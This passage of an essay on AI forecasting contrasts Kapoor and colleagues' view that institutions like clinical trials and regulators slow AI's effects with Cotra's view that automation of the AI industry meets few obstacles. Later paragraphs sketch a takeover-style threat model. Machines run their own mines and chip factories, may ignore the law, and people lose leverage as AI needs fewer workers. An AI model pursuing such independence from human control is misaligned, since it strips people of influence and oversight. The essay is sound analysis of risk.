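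Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly. Sceptics answer that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials and ask how to make them faster, perhaps by doing some testing in computer simulations. On this view, a machine that equalled all the world's chemists would change medicine only as fast as regulators and hospitals let it, so their decisions would matter at least as much as when the machine arrived.

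Kapoor and colleagues say that two groups that usually oppose each other agree on this question. Many heads of AI companies predict that superintelligence will easily overcome obstacles, and some of the industry's harshest critics assume the same, so those critics concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues prefer a mixture of defences, of which aligning the models is only one. They consider society's resilience the most neglected of these defences, and expect very capable models to remain widely available whatever any one company does.

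They also doubt that machines are as close to automating research as many forecasts imply. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, and they consider self-improving AI a serious enough possibility to need early warnings.

Their argument is persuasive about machines that work through human institutions. A drug company waits for trials because it wants to sell to patients legally. Machines that ran their own mines and chip factories would have no patients to sell to and might have no interest in the law. If Cotra is right that little will delay automation within the AI industry, then automation will face the fewest obstacles in the part of the economy that matters most for self-sufficiency.

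Slow institutions can also add to the risk. Suppose a government takes two years to write a rule about AI. If models improve twice as fast as they used to, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, they will have made what was once four years of progress by the time the rule is written, and it will be out of date. In the meantime, companies and armies would have to decide more for themselves, and people could gradually lose influence through those decisions. Kapoor and colleagues, who say institutions badly need reform, would presumably see this as a reason for it.

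The disagreement over which point is critical shrinks if AI's dependence on people is a matter of degree. A small group of workers is easier to coerce than a large one, so people would lose most of their leverage before machines became fully self-sufficient, as the number of workers AI needs fell from tens of millions towards 1,000. Cotra expects an ambiguous period near the end, when robots would be everywhere, people would still do odd jobs throughout the industry, and nobody would be sure whether the machines could operate without them.
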